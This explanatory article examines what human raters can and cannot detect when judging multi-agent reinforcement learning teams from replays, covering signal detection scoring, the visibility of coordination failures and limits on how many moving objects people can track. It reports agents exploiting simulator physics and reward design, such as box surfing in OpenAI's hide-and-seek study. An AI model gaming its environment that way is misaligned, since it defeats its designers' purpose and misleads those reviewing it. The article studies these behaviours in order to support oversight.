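# What people can and cannot see when they judge agent teams from replays

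## What a replay reviewer is asked to judge

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In reinforcement learning, the goal is to maximise a number called the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions increase it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one world, where each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Such agents sometimes develop joint behaviour that nobody programmed, such as one blocking a doorway while another fetches a box. Researchers call this emergent coordination. Here, "emergent" means that the behaviour results from interaction and that no single agent accounts for it, as in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025).

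People who train agents often check what the agents have learned by watching them. A replay is a recording of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), shown as video, moving symbols or a step-by-step log. A rater is a person who watches replays and records a judgement. Raters mostly look for coordination failures, in which individually competent agents make incompatible choices, and exploits, which are behaviours that score well under the rules or the reward but defeat their purpose.

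### The hide-and-seek experiment

A well-known experiment from OpenAI contains both teamwork and exploits. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders receive +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the reverse. The only other term in the reward is a penalty for agents that stray too far outside the play area, so agents are not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

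At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to drag boxes together and lock them in place as a fort. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort and jump in. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to haul the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers thought this was the last stage. But at around 380 million episodes, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the floor to the fort. The team called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box first. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* places this stage at 458 million games.

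Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are off the ground. If an agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI's own list of surprises, which the trade site Packt Hub reproduces, includes three similar behaviors. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running a ramp at a wall at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

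A rater who has only the replay cannot tell whether box surfing is a fault, because that depends on what the designers wanted from the game. Baker and colleagues count it among six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but later in the same paper they list it with cases of agents "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Both descriptions seem fair, since the seekers did their job by finding the hiders but also did something no physical body could do.

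### Telling apart, classifying, locating, explaining

A rater might be shown two replays of the same arena, one from before box surfing appeared and one from after. She might tell them apart by noticing that the seekers behave differently. She might classify them by saying which one contains the exploit. She might locate the exploit by identifying the seeker, the box and the approximate time step when it starts. Or she might explain it by working out that the movement force still acts when the agent has left the floor. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a rater could easily point to the sliding box but blame a drawing error in the video, and an engineer who believed her would repair the wrong software.

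The best evidence that people can tell real behaviour from simulated behaviour without knowing which is real comes from a study of pedestrians, so it applies to learned agents only by analogy. Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, took the recorded paths of people crossing a university hall in Edinburgh and built simulations with matching numbers of walkers, entrances and exits. They drew both kinds identically, as dots with arrows seen from above, and showed 384 students six pairs side by side, asking which crowd in each pair was real. If the students had been guessing, about 3 per cent would have got all six pairs right or all six wrong. Just over 40 per cent did, with 36 per cent getting every pair wrong and fewer than 4 per cent getting every pair right. A large minority could therefore consistently tell the recordings from the simulations, but most of them took the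 simulations to be the real crowds.

Their written reasons show that the students noticed real differences between the simulation and the real walkers but mistook which was which. Seventy-two students cited abrupt or random changes of movement as a sign of the simulation, and 22 thought that real people would keep their distance from one another. In fact, the real walkers turned suddenly and came close to each other, while the simulation used a formula that pushed its walkers apart. When Webster and Amos showed the films one at a time to another 156 students, the average score was 4.47 out of 12, still below what guessing would give.

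These viewers were untrained, and Webster and Amos leave open whether experts on crowds would do better. *A Turing test for collective motion*, an earlier study by Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter, found something similar with schools of fish. According to Webster and Amos, people could tell real and simulated fish apart but did not necessarily know which were real. If a rater says that one agent replay looks odd beside another, that is worth following up. Her verdict that the odd one is the bad one needs separate support, since it may rest on an idea of good teamwork (smooth, purposeful, nicely spaced) that has little to do with how the agents work.

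A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to score the reason as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this by asking language models to audit recommendations containing planted errors. They counted a "right-reason hit" only if the auditor named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, and 98 per cent of the catches qualified. But the task was made easier by always displaying the disproving evidence, and the auditors were models, so the result gives no estimate of how people would do with a fault buried in a long recording.

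*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes three ways a reviewer can go wrong. The relevant cue may be inaccessible, the reviewer may not detect it, or the reviewer may misinterpret it. The students in the crowd experiment had access to the cues and detected them, so they went wrong in interpretation. A rater whose camera never showed the hiders locking the ramps would miss that cue regardless of skill.

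### Scoring a rater

To score raters on classification, a researcher gives them a mixture of faulty and sound replays and asks whether each one contains a fault. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of faulty replays that the rater reports as faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of sound replays that the rater wrongly reports as faulty. The test must include both kinds of replay. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a memory test in which every correct answer is yes. A person who answers yes to everything scores 100 per cent, so the score doesn't show whether that person remembers anything.

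Precision is the share of a rater's reports that identify real faults. It depends partly on prevalence, the share of replays that contain a fault. When prevalence falls, precision falls too, even if the rater works exactly as before.

Signal detection theory separates how well a rater can see a difference from how willing she is to report one. Suppose each replay leaves the rater with some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty replays but varying a good deal, so that some sound replays look worse than some faulty ones. She reports a fault whenever the impression passes a threshold, her criterion. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from faulty replays and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion measure c is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and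 Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A positive c means reluctance to report, a negative c means readiness. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading, so it is worth checking before comparing studies.)

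A rater with a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. She can tell faulty replays from sound ones moderately well, and she leans towards not reporting a fault. Suppose two colleagues have the same d′, but one is more cautious than she is and the other reports faults more readily, and each of them watches 100 faulty and 100 sound replays.

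| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Replays reported | Precision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 70 | 86% | 75% |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.53 | 1.29 | 32 | 94% | 64% |
| Ready to report | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 130 | 69% | 75% |

The cautious rater finds half as many faults as the original rater and reports fewer than half as many replays, yet he tells good from bad just as well. Ranking the three raters by hit rate, or by the share of correct verdicts, would put him last. He needs a different instruction, perhaps "report anything you'd want a colleague to look at", rather than training in how to spot faults. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a similar case from industry, where quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes while their ability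 to see the faults stays the same.

A reviewer's criterion can shift for reasons unrelated to the work under review. When Chen and colleagues gave model auditors a more elaborate account of the steps behind a recommendation, the auditors' hit rate stayed at 99 per cent or above, but the most susceptible auditor's false alarm rate on correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI decision support, whose thresholds for accepting evidence can differ even when their overall performance is equal.

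The way a study poses its question also changes the results. A rater who sees a faulty and a sound replay together and must pick the faulty one needs no criterion, because she can choose whichever looks worse. Under the standard assumptions, a d′ of 1.53 corresponds to about 86 per cent correct on such pairs. One experiment could therefore find that people pick the faulty replay 86 per cent of the time, and another that they detect 60 per cent of faults, even if both tested the same people.

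The standard analysis assumes that the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread for faulty and sound replays. This can be tested with graded confidence ratings but not with simple yes/no answers. Small tests can also produce a hit rate of 1 or a false alarm rate of 0, neither of which has a finite z. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of replays of each kind, so 10 faults found out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. d′ can also be negative. The students who mislabelled every crowd would get a strongly negative score, although they plainly saw a difference.

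### Where the right answer comes from

All of these measures require ground truth, an independently known answer for each replay. Once the designers decide that box surfing counts as a fault, someone can check the simulator's record for a box that moves while the agent holding it is on top. The record has no comparable entry for coordination.

Baker and colleagues describe hiders who each bring their own box to the building site, and they interpret this as efficient division of labour. They may be right, but hiders who went for the nearest free box would often look the same. They also report that teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes than a lone hider. Two hiders who ignored each other would presumably also lock more boxes than one, so these figures don't settle the question. In a simpler arena, one hider drags a box out of a corner and passes it to a teammate.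 This is more persuasive to watch, but the evidence is again one reading of one recording.

Good results don't prove that agents coordinated. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that a then-leading algorithm performed well on a predator-prey pursuit task while its agents showed no coordinated behaviour. Agents can also coordinate successfully while interpreting the same signals differently, as they did in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025).

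Agents can move together without working as a team. Riedl (2025) studied groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent guessed a number, without communicating, until the group's guesses added up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent was told only that the total was "too high" or "too low". Agents who get the same feedback tend to shift in the same direction at the same time, which can look like teamwork but in this game makes the total swing back and forth past the target. To separate such patterns from agents complementing one another, Riedl compared the real records with shuffled versions that broke the link between agents or between identities. With plain instructions, the groups showed strong patterns over time but little coordinated alignment across agents.

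Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, had planned to use the statistical dependence between two predators' moves to tell one form of coordination from another. They found that this dependence rises whenever both predators react to the same situation, even if neither responds to the other. They also note that encirclement, which most viewers would surely call teamwork, can come from simple rules that each agent follows independently. They therefore change the team and run it again. A partner swap replaces an agent's usual teammate, and if the team does worse, the agent's success depended on that partner. A related test measures how much more a pair gains from hunting together than its members gain when each hunts with a random partner. The difference is zero for two independent hunters. Before saying that a team coordinates, Atif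 and colleagues also require that its predators flank prey, or catch it together, more often than random predators do.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a more invasive test, in which researchers interfered with each agent's model of its teammate in a cooking game. They found that the agents relied heavily on which way the teammate was facing. All of these tests require the agents, or at least full numerical records and a comparison, so a person with only a video can't do any of them.

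Agreement among several raters is not a reliable guide to the right answer. Raters can see equally well and still disagree. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists were alarmed in 1949 to learn that different specialists classified the same X-ray differently. The specialists differed partly because they used different criteria. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. In the crowd experiment, about 140 students gave identical answers to all six pairs, all of them wrong, and about 14 students got everything right. An analyst who had only the answer sheets and trusted agreement would have rejected the 14 correct ones.

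## Which coordination failures a replay can show

A rater who looks for coordination failures needs a precise definition of them. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines them as failures that arise from "incompatible action choices among the agents" and not from one agent's inability to act well alone. The team misses its shared objective even though each agent takes the action that it rates most highly. For example, it is a coordination failure if two robots each stop at a doorway to let the other through, but not if one robot holds up the team by hitting the door frame because it never learned to steer.

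A rater can often see that two agents' choices clashed. But one recording won't show her whether each agent would have done well with another partner, or whether each took the action it rated most highly. She can usually confirm only part of the definition of a coordination failure, and how much depends on the kind of failure.

| What a viewer needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A single frame | Two agents collide, or choose the same target |
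| A stretch of time | Two robots keep backing away from each other |
| Another run to compare with | Every agent arrives, but a quicker joint plan existed |
| Data that the picture leaves out | One agent misleads another with a message that isn't on screen |

This sorting by visibility is an inference, because the studies behind it measured agents and did not test people watching replays. They counted events inside the simulator or ran the team again under altered conditions. Their results show what a recording must contain for anyone to find the fault, but not how often viewers would find it.

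### Failures visible in a single moment

A viewer can see a collision in a single frame, and may also be able to see two agents going for the same target in one frame if the replay shows what each agent has chosen. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test world called STAT, in which agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. When several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one keeps it and the simulator forces the others to idle for that time step. The viewer can see this conflict as two lines meeting if the replay draws a line from each agent to its chosen task. If the replay shows only positions, she sees an agent pause for one step, which could have many causes.

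A replay can show that a clash happened without showing whether it affected the team's performance. Cardei and colleagues retrained three kinds of team with an added penalty for agents that lost such a clash. Clashes fell by 22, 12 and 4 per cent, but the teams' task scores changed by less than 0.4 per cent. A rater who had reported every clash would have been right about the events but would have directed the engineers to a problem that had very little effect on the score.

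Gross and colleagues studied the same question in reverse, starting with bad episodes and checking them for visible clashes. They count an episode as a failure if its total reward is among the lowest 5 per cent for the agents under test. In their section on threats to validity, they concede that this rule can't separate a coordination failure from one agent playing badly, and they limit their claims to low-reward episodes. To find out how closely low reward coincides with coordination failure, they searched 25,000 episodes per configuration for two events that don't depend on the reward threshold.

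In a game called Simple Spread, agents are supposed to cover separate landmarks, and the event was a collision between two of them. In Speaker Listener, one agent can speak but not move and the other can move but not speak, and the event was the listener ending up nearest to a landmark other than the speaker's goal. The researchers tested teams with centralised training, where all agents share one neural network, and with decentralised training, where each has its own. The last column below, calculated from their figures and the 5 per cent failure rate, gives the precision of a rater who reported every episode containing the event, with low reward as the ground truth.

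| Event | Training | Share of low-reward episodes | Share of other episodes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% | 7% |
| Collision | Decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% | 10% |
| Wrong landmark | Centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% | 7% |
| Wrong landmark | Decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% | 7% |

The events were 1.4 to 2.2 times as common in low-reward episodes as in the rest, but this association is too weak for a rater to rely on. If she reported every collision, about nine in ten of her reports would be of episodes with acceptable rewards, and she would miss more than half of the low-reward episodes. If she reported every wrong landmark instead, she would catch almost every low-reward episode but flag two thirds of all the episodes she watched.

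A collision between real robots is a fault whatever the score, so low reward isn't always the right measure of failure. Gross and colleagues note that their rule overlooks any danger that the reward function doesn't penalise. In that case, the rater's list of collisions is more useful than the list of low scores.

### Failures visible only over time

Some failures consist of moves that look sensible one at a time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes three of them. In a deadlock, robots block one another and none can proceed. In a livelock, they keep moving but make no progress, as when two robots detect a possible collision and each retreats to let the other pass. A still image of this would look like robots giving way to each other. Oscillation is a recurring pattern that holds up progress, either in the robots' movements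 or in the rules for resolving their conflicts, as when fixing one deadlock causes another, which leads back to the first. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) notes more generally that moves which are feasible and safe when made can still end in deadlock or livelock.

The rules used to detect these failures automatically suggest what a viewer would have to track. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for steering many agents across a grid to their separate destinations without collisions. The learned part of the system often left an agent moving back and forth between two squares. The system's detector flags an agent that has not reached its destination, is back on a square it occupied within the last few time steps (usually fewer than three),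 and has the same neighbours in the same places as it did then.

Other stalls take longer to confirm. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a trigger that fires when a robot has not advanced to the next waypoint on its route within a set time and has not yet reached its goal.

Both rules use the agent's destination, so if the replay doesn't mark destinations, a viewer may be unable to tell a stuck agent from one that has arrived. If fast playback shows only every second step, an agent that alternates between two squares will seem to be parked.

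An idle teammate is similarly hard to judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit because the whole team shares the reward. A frame of an agent standing still is not evidence of free-riding, since the agent may be waiting for help. In Level-Based Foraging, a benchmark game that Cardei and colleagues also used, each agent has a strength level and some food items need several agents to lift them together, so an agent standing beside a heavy item may be right to wait. If the agents beside the item are strong enough together but too few try to lift at the same moment, the researchers count a synchronisation failure.

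A team can also look well coordinated because it is doing very little. Cardei and colleagues compared two training methods, MAPPO and IPPO, in a simulated warehouse where four robots fetch shelves. Under MAPPO only 0.16 per cent of attempted forward moves failed, against 2.27 per cent under IPPO, so a rater looking for traffic jams would prefer the MAPPO team. But that team averaged only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7 for the IPPO team, so its robots seem to have stayed out of each other's way largely because they did so little of the task.

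### Equal scores, different teamwork

The warehouse case is one reason why Cardei and colleagues don't propose a single coordination score. They group their measures under four headings and read them together with the results. Interference and redundancy covers agents that obstruct one another or duplicate work. Coordinated task completion covers whether agents finish joint work. Participation and division of labour covers how the useful work is spread across the team, and coordination efficiency covers the delays, inactivity and wasted actions involved in making progress. The counts vary with the game. For example, interference means agents choosing the same task in STAT, failed lifts in the foraging game and failed forward moves in the warehouse.

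These counts can differ widely between teams with nearly the same score. In the two-agent foraging game with full visibility, a team trained with MAPPO scored 0.984 and a team trained with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns for itself, scored 0.994. The independent learners had 65 per cent fewer failed lifts than the MAPPO team and collected food at a 16 per cent higher rate. A replay could add to the scores here, because viewers can see a failed lift.

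The pattern was common in STAT. Of 276 comparisons between training methods, 121 had scores within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, one team had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one team had at least twice as many double choices. Ratios like these can exaggerate differences between small numbers. In one case, with three agents and six tasks on the smallest grid, MAPPO and a related method called MAA2C scored about 215 and 214. The MAPPO team made about one double choice for every 19 occasions when agents were choosing tasks, and the MAA2C team made about one for every five. A viewer might well notice that difference over several episodes if the replay showed the choices. It is less clear that the difference should matter to her, because the penalty for clashes changed the scores so little.

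Viewers have to follow a replay more closely to judge hand-overs between agents. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and deliver. They count an interdependence whenever one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call it constructive only if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

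In a kitchen where either player could do the whole job alone, two types of agent, COLE and HSP, each played with a copy of themselves, and both pairs scored 120. The COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and 6.58 unproductive ones, while the HSP pair averaged 1.82 and 12.32. A viewer who only counted hand-overs would probably miss this difference, because the totals were close, at about 17 for COLE and 14 for HSP. To see it, she would have to follow each onion and check whether it reached a soup.

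People also took part in the study, but they played alongside the agents and did not judge replays. In the same kitchen, the agents failed to take up between 70 and 98 per cent of the interdependencies that their human partners started. On a replay, this would appear as an onion left on the counter that nobody picks up. A rater could easily see the onion, but might need some idea of the human's plan to recognise that an agent should have collected it.

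In the games with people, the correlation between a team's score and its number of constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in kitchen layouts that required both players and 0.19 in layouts where cooperation was optional. So before inferring teamwork from a good score, a reviewer should find out whether one agent could have earned it alone.

### Failures visible only by comparison

A team of agents in a crowded warehouse can waste a lot of time even if every agent reaches its destination and none collides, stalls or idles. Jain and colleagues measure this by adding up all the agents' travel times and comparing the sum with the total if each agent could take its shortest route with nobody else around. Agents in a crowd must sometimes give way, so a team can exceed that minimum without having made a mistake. A better test is to compare the team's plan with another plan for the same start and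 destinations. On crowded maps, their combination of learning and search consistently found joint plans with lower total travel times than a leading search program did. The slower plans still brought every agent to its destination, so a rater who watched only those would have had little reason to complain.

The predator-prey study by Atif and colleagues contains a starker example. Two predators hunted two faster prey on a five-by-five grid. The predators had learned a value for every combination of their two actions. In one version, each predator chose its move by averaging over everything its partner might do, and the pair needed 40.8 steps on average to make two captures. In another, both acted on the best combination and needed 23.7 steps. Someone who had seen only the slower hunts could not have known that 42 per cent of the steps were avoidable.

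Comparison is also the way to find out whether agents worked together or merely happened to fit. In their partner swaps, Atif and colleagues tried two kinds of replacement. One was a predator that moves at random. The other was a predator from a separate training run, which can hunt but has never learned alongside its new teammate. Losing a skilled partner hurts any team, so the random replacement needs careful accounting, and the researchers compute what they call the pair beating its parts. If C is the number of captures per step, A and B are the trained predators and R is a random one, the measure comes to:

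gain = C(A, B) − C(A, R) − C(R, B) + C(R, R)

Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, and a pair with one trained and one random predator makes 5. Each trained predator then adds 3 captures, so two trained predators hunting independently should make 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. A trained pair that makes 8 has a gain of zero, however coordinated it looks, and one that makes 11 has gained 3 from hunting together.

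On the small grid, the researchers tried 24 combinations of learning methods, speeds and stamina limits. In 20 of them, the trained predators were together at a capture more often than random predators facing the same prey, but the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. Even those two gains disappeared when every agent always took its best move instead of moving at random 10 per cent of the time. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the trained predators were on opposite sides of a prey less often than random ones, because they mostly approached it from the same side. On a larger grid, no combination passed the test for coordination.

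Swapping in a partner from another training run was less conclusive. Atif and colleagues had predicted that predators trained independently would depend more on their usual partner than centrally trained ones. The main replays did not support the prediction, and the replays with best moves only gave a mixed result. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the random-partner control, which also has limits. One predator can catch a prey alone in this game, so the predators never needed to cooperate. With ten training runs per condition, the analysis would also miss any effect that did not appear in nearly all of them. The result shows that being together at the kill, which a viewer would find persuasive, was poor evidence of cooperation here, but it doesn't show that learned hunters never cooperate.

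A programming default produced an even less meaningful resemblance to teamwork. On the larger grid, the agents often rated several moves equally, and one version of the program broke ties by choosing the first move on its list, a step to the right, so its agents tended to move the same way. This increased the statistical dependence between the two predators' moves in all 12 combinations of method and setting and would probably have made them look a little more like a team on screen, but they gained nothing from hunting together.

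A reviewer who can't run the agents again can still compare the numerical log with a shuffled copy of it. One of the shuffles in Riedl's number-guessing study shifts each agent's record in time by a different amount, which keeps each agent's own habits but breaks the alignment between agents. Any pattern that remains after the shift doesn't depend on the agents responding to each other at the time. Using tests of this kind, Riedl found that agents in a group complemented one another in pursuit of the target only when they had individual personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should run such tests before they attribute a team's success to emergence.

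### Failures absent from the picture

In the Speaker Listener game, the speaker's only contribution is a message. A replay of moving symbols would show the listener travelling to a landmark and stopping, but the viewer can't tell that the listener chose the wrong landmark unless the display marks the speaker's goal. She also needs to see the message to tell whether the speaker sent a bad signal or the listener misread a good one, which an engineer would need to know before retraining either agent. A longer recording wouldn't make up for a display that leaves out the goal or the message.

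Agents can also disagree without exchanging messages. Gross and colleagues study agents that compute a Q-value for every available action at each step and take the action with the highest. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total reward to come if it takes a particular action now and its best actions afterwards. Agents that train on one shared reward should have roughly the same expectations of any given situation. When they don't, at least one of them is wrong about what will happen.

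The researchers' example has two agents in the same state. One expects its best action to lead to a total reward of 100, and the other expects only 20 from its own best action. Perhaps the first is counting on help that the second has no intention of giving. To turn this into a test, Gross and colleagues take each agent's highest Q-value, find the absolute difference for every pair of agents, and add the differences up:

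D(s) = sum over all pairs of |Qᵢ(max) − Qⱼ(max)|

Here D(s) is 80. If a third agent expected 90, the three pairs would differ by 80, 10 and 70, and D(s) would be the sum, 160. Some disagreement is normal, so the researchers first measure D at the start of 25 episodes and set a threshold that is higher than D in about 90 per cent of starting states. A state with D above the threshold counts as having a Q-value gap.

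The gap takes one calculation per agent and no simulation, so Gross and colleagues use it to choose which starting positions to test. In Speaker Listener with decentralised training, combining the gap with a search for difficult starting positions led to failure in 22.7 per cent of the episodes run, compared with 10.8 per cent for the search alone and 5.0 per cent for random starts. The gap doesn't always help. For three centrally trained agents in Simple Spread, random starts with a gap led to failure less often than random starts in general, 3.4 per cent against 5.0.

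A viewer can't see this, because an agent that expects 100 and an agent that expects 20 can set off across the floor in the same way. A developer could plot D under the video if the agents compute separate Q-values, but under many training methods they don't. The plot would be more useful in some settings than in others. With two decentralised agents in Simple Spread, 82 per cent of failures had a gap at some point, most of them only after the start, but so did 38 per cent of acceptable episodes. With centralised training the figures were 26 and 25 per cent, so the plot would not have helped a rater tell failures from acceptable episodes. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, between 63 and 85 per cent of failures never had a gap.

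One of the episodes that Gross and colleagues examined closely suggests why a small D does not show that the agents' estimates are accurate. The two agents' best estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. Both agents expected a total reward of around −40, but the episode ended at −83. Each overestimated the reward by about 43 points, nearly ten times the difference between their estimates. If they had overestimated it by exactly the same amount, there would have been no difference to detect.

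## Following many agents at once and recognising group behaviour

Even if a replay shows everything a rater needs, including the agents' destinations and messages, she can follow only a few moving agents at once. People are much better at taking in a group as a whole. A rater may recognise a flock at a glance without knowing what any one member is doing.

Psychologists and roboticists have measured how well people follow many agents at once and recognise group behaviour, mostly with dots or simple symbols on a screen. The groups in their experiments were fish, pedestrians or simulations with fixed rules, so the results apply to trained agents only by analogy.

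### How many moving things a person can follow

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) started this line of research with an experiment in *Tracking multiple independent targets*. They showed seven students ten identical plus signs, and one to five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved about at random, changing speed and direction every few hundred milliseconds. At least three seconds later, one sign briefly turned into a solid square, and the student had to press a key only if that sign was a target. The targets looked like the other signs, so the student could only know by having followed them from the start.

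With five targets, the students responded to 85.6 per cent of the flashes on a target, though the least accurate student missed 28 per cent. If they responded only to targets they were still following, they were following about 4.3 of the five. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a viewer who switched quickly from one target to the next, updating one position at a time, would have scored no more than about 40 per cent in their second experiment. The students scored 87 per cent, so they were probably following several targets at once.

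Later experiments usually found a limit of about four, but the limit depends on how fast the targets move. *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007) put 16 circles on a screen and marked between one and eight as targets. Viewers adjusted the speed until they found the fastest at which they could follow every target for about five seconds. That speed fell with each added target, by 30 per cent between one and two alone. This is evidence against the idea that the visual system has four separate trackers, which should follow four targets as fast as one. Viewers could follow up to eight targets at slow speeds but only one at very high speeds. Alvarez and Franconeri also report that when someone tries to follow four targets at the top speed for one, the targets seem to scatter at once and the viewer may lose all of them. A rater who tries to watch the whole team may therefore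 follow fewer agents than if she had picked two.

Researchers disagree about why speed matters. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* argues that the difficulty comes from objects getting close together. In its two experiments, large changes in speed and tracking time made no difference as long as the spacing stayed the same. Franconeri also reports that people tracked just as well on a display four times larger, where everything moved four times as fast, but still did worse when objects were crowded. In the experiments in *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources*, however, the objects stayed far apart, and people still needed a much lower speed to follow two than to follow one.

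If only the spacing between agents limits how many a rater can follow, playing the recording in slow motion shouldn't help much, because the agents still pass one another just as closely and just as often. If speed itself uses up attention, slow motion should let the rater follow more of them. The evidence from widely spaced objects makes slow motion worth trying when agents move fast. A bigger screen seems less promising, because the agents would be just as crowded relative to their size.

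Where the agents are on the screen can matter too. In *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013) found that extra targets lowered the top speed at which people could track if they were in the same half of the visual field, left or right, as the original targets. Extra targets in the other half had no significant effect. Holcombe's (2023) review, *Attending to Moving Objects*, adds that people can keep up with more positions than features such as colour and shape. So a rater might know where a robot is but fail to notice that its status light has turned red.

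Some people can follow more objects than others. Alvarez and Franconeri cite studies in which expertise and video game playing raised the number, and one in which viewers did better by imagining the targets as the corners of a single changing shape. The evidence on athletes is mixed. *The relationship between visual attention and expertise in sports* (Memmert, Simons and Grimme, 2009) found that expert handball players did no better than novices on a standard tracking test. *Professional athletes have extraordinary skills for rapidly learning complex and neutral dynamic visual scenes* (Faubert, 2013) found that professional players improved faster than students when they practised a three-dimensional version. Even a viewer who could follow two or three extra objects would still be following far fewer than the 22 players in a football match.

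### How many pairs a viewer can cover

Coordination is about how agents act towards one another, so a rater needs to watch pairs of agents as well as single ones. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A rater who follows four agents follows both members of 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs, however large the group is.

| Agents in the group | Pairs in the group | Pairs covered by following four | Share covered |
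|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| 22 (two football teams) | 231 | 6 | 2.6% |

Suppose one pair in a team of ten robots keeps failing to coordinate, and the rater picks four robots at random to follow. She has a 13 per cent chance of following both members of the faulty pair. She would need at least eight viewings to cover all 45 pairs, and at least 39 to cover every pair among the 22 footballers. If the failure involves three robots, her chance of following all three is 4 in 120, or about 3 per cent.

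A real viewer may do better than this, because a collision can catch her eye even if she wasn't following either robot. Robots that obstruct each other are also usually close together, so she could follow a cluster of neighbours instead of picking robots at random. But even if she follows both robots in a pair, she may not notice what is wrong between them.

If a program that reads the log can point to the faulty pair, the rater needs to follow only two robots. Even a program that is right only half the time helps a great deal. Suppose the rater follows the two robots it flags plus two others chosen at random. When the program is wrong, she still covers five of the other 44 pairs, so her overall chance of following the faulty pair is about 56 per cent. Without the program, she would have to follow eight robots at once to do slightly better, at 62 per cent.

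### Visible but unnoticed

Guiding viewers to concentrate on one thing can make them miss another in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), viewers watched a video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and the other in black, and counted one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit or, in other versions, a woman with an umbrella walked through the middle of the game. Of the 192 viewers, 46 per cent did not notice.

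Viewers who counted the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, which was also black, more often than those who counted the white team's. Viewers noticed it less often when the counting was harder, for example when they had to keep separate totals for bounced passes and passes through the air.

A rater told to count blocked doorways is in much the same position. She might miss a robot driving out of the arena, especially if it looks different from the ones she is watching. Unlike the basketball viewers, she expects to find faults. That should help, but perhaps not much, as radiologists searching scans for disease have missed a gorilla too. Watching once with the program's hints and once without them, preferably without counting anything, seems an easy precaution.

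### Seeing intentions that are not there

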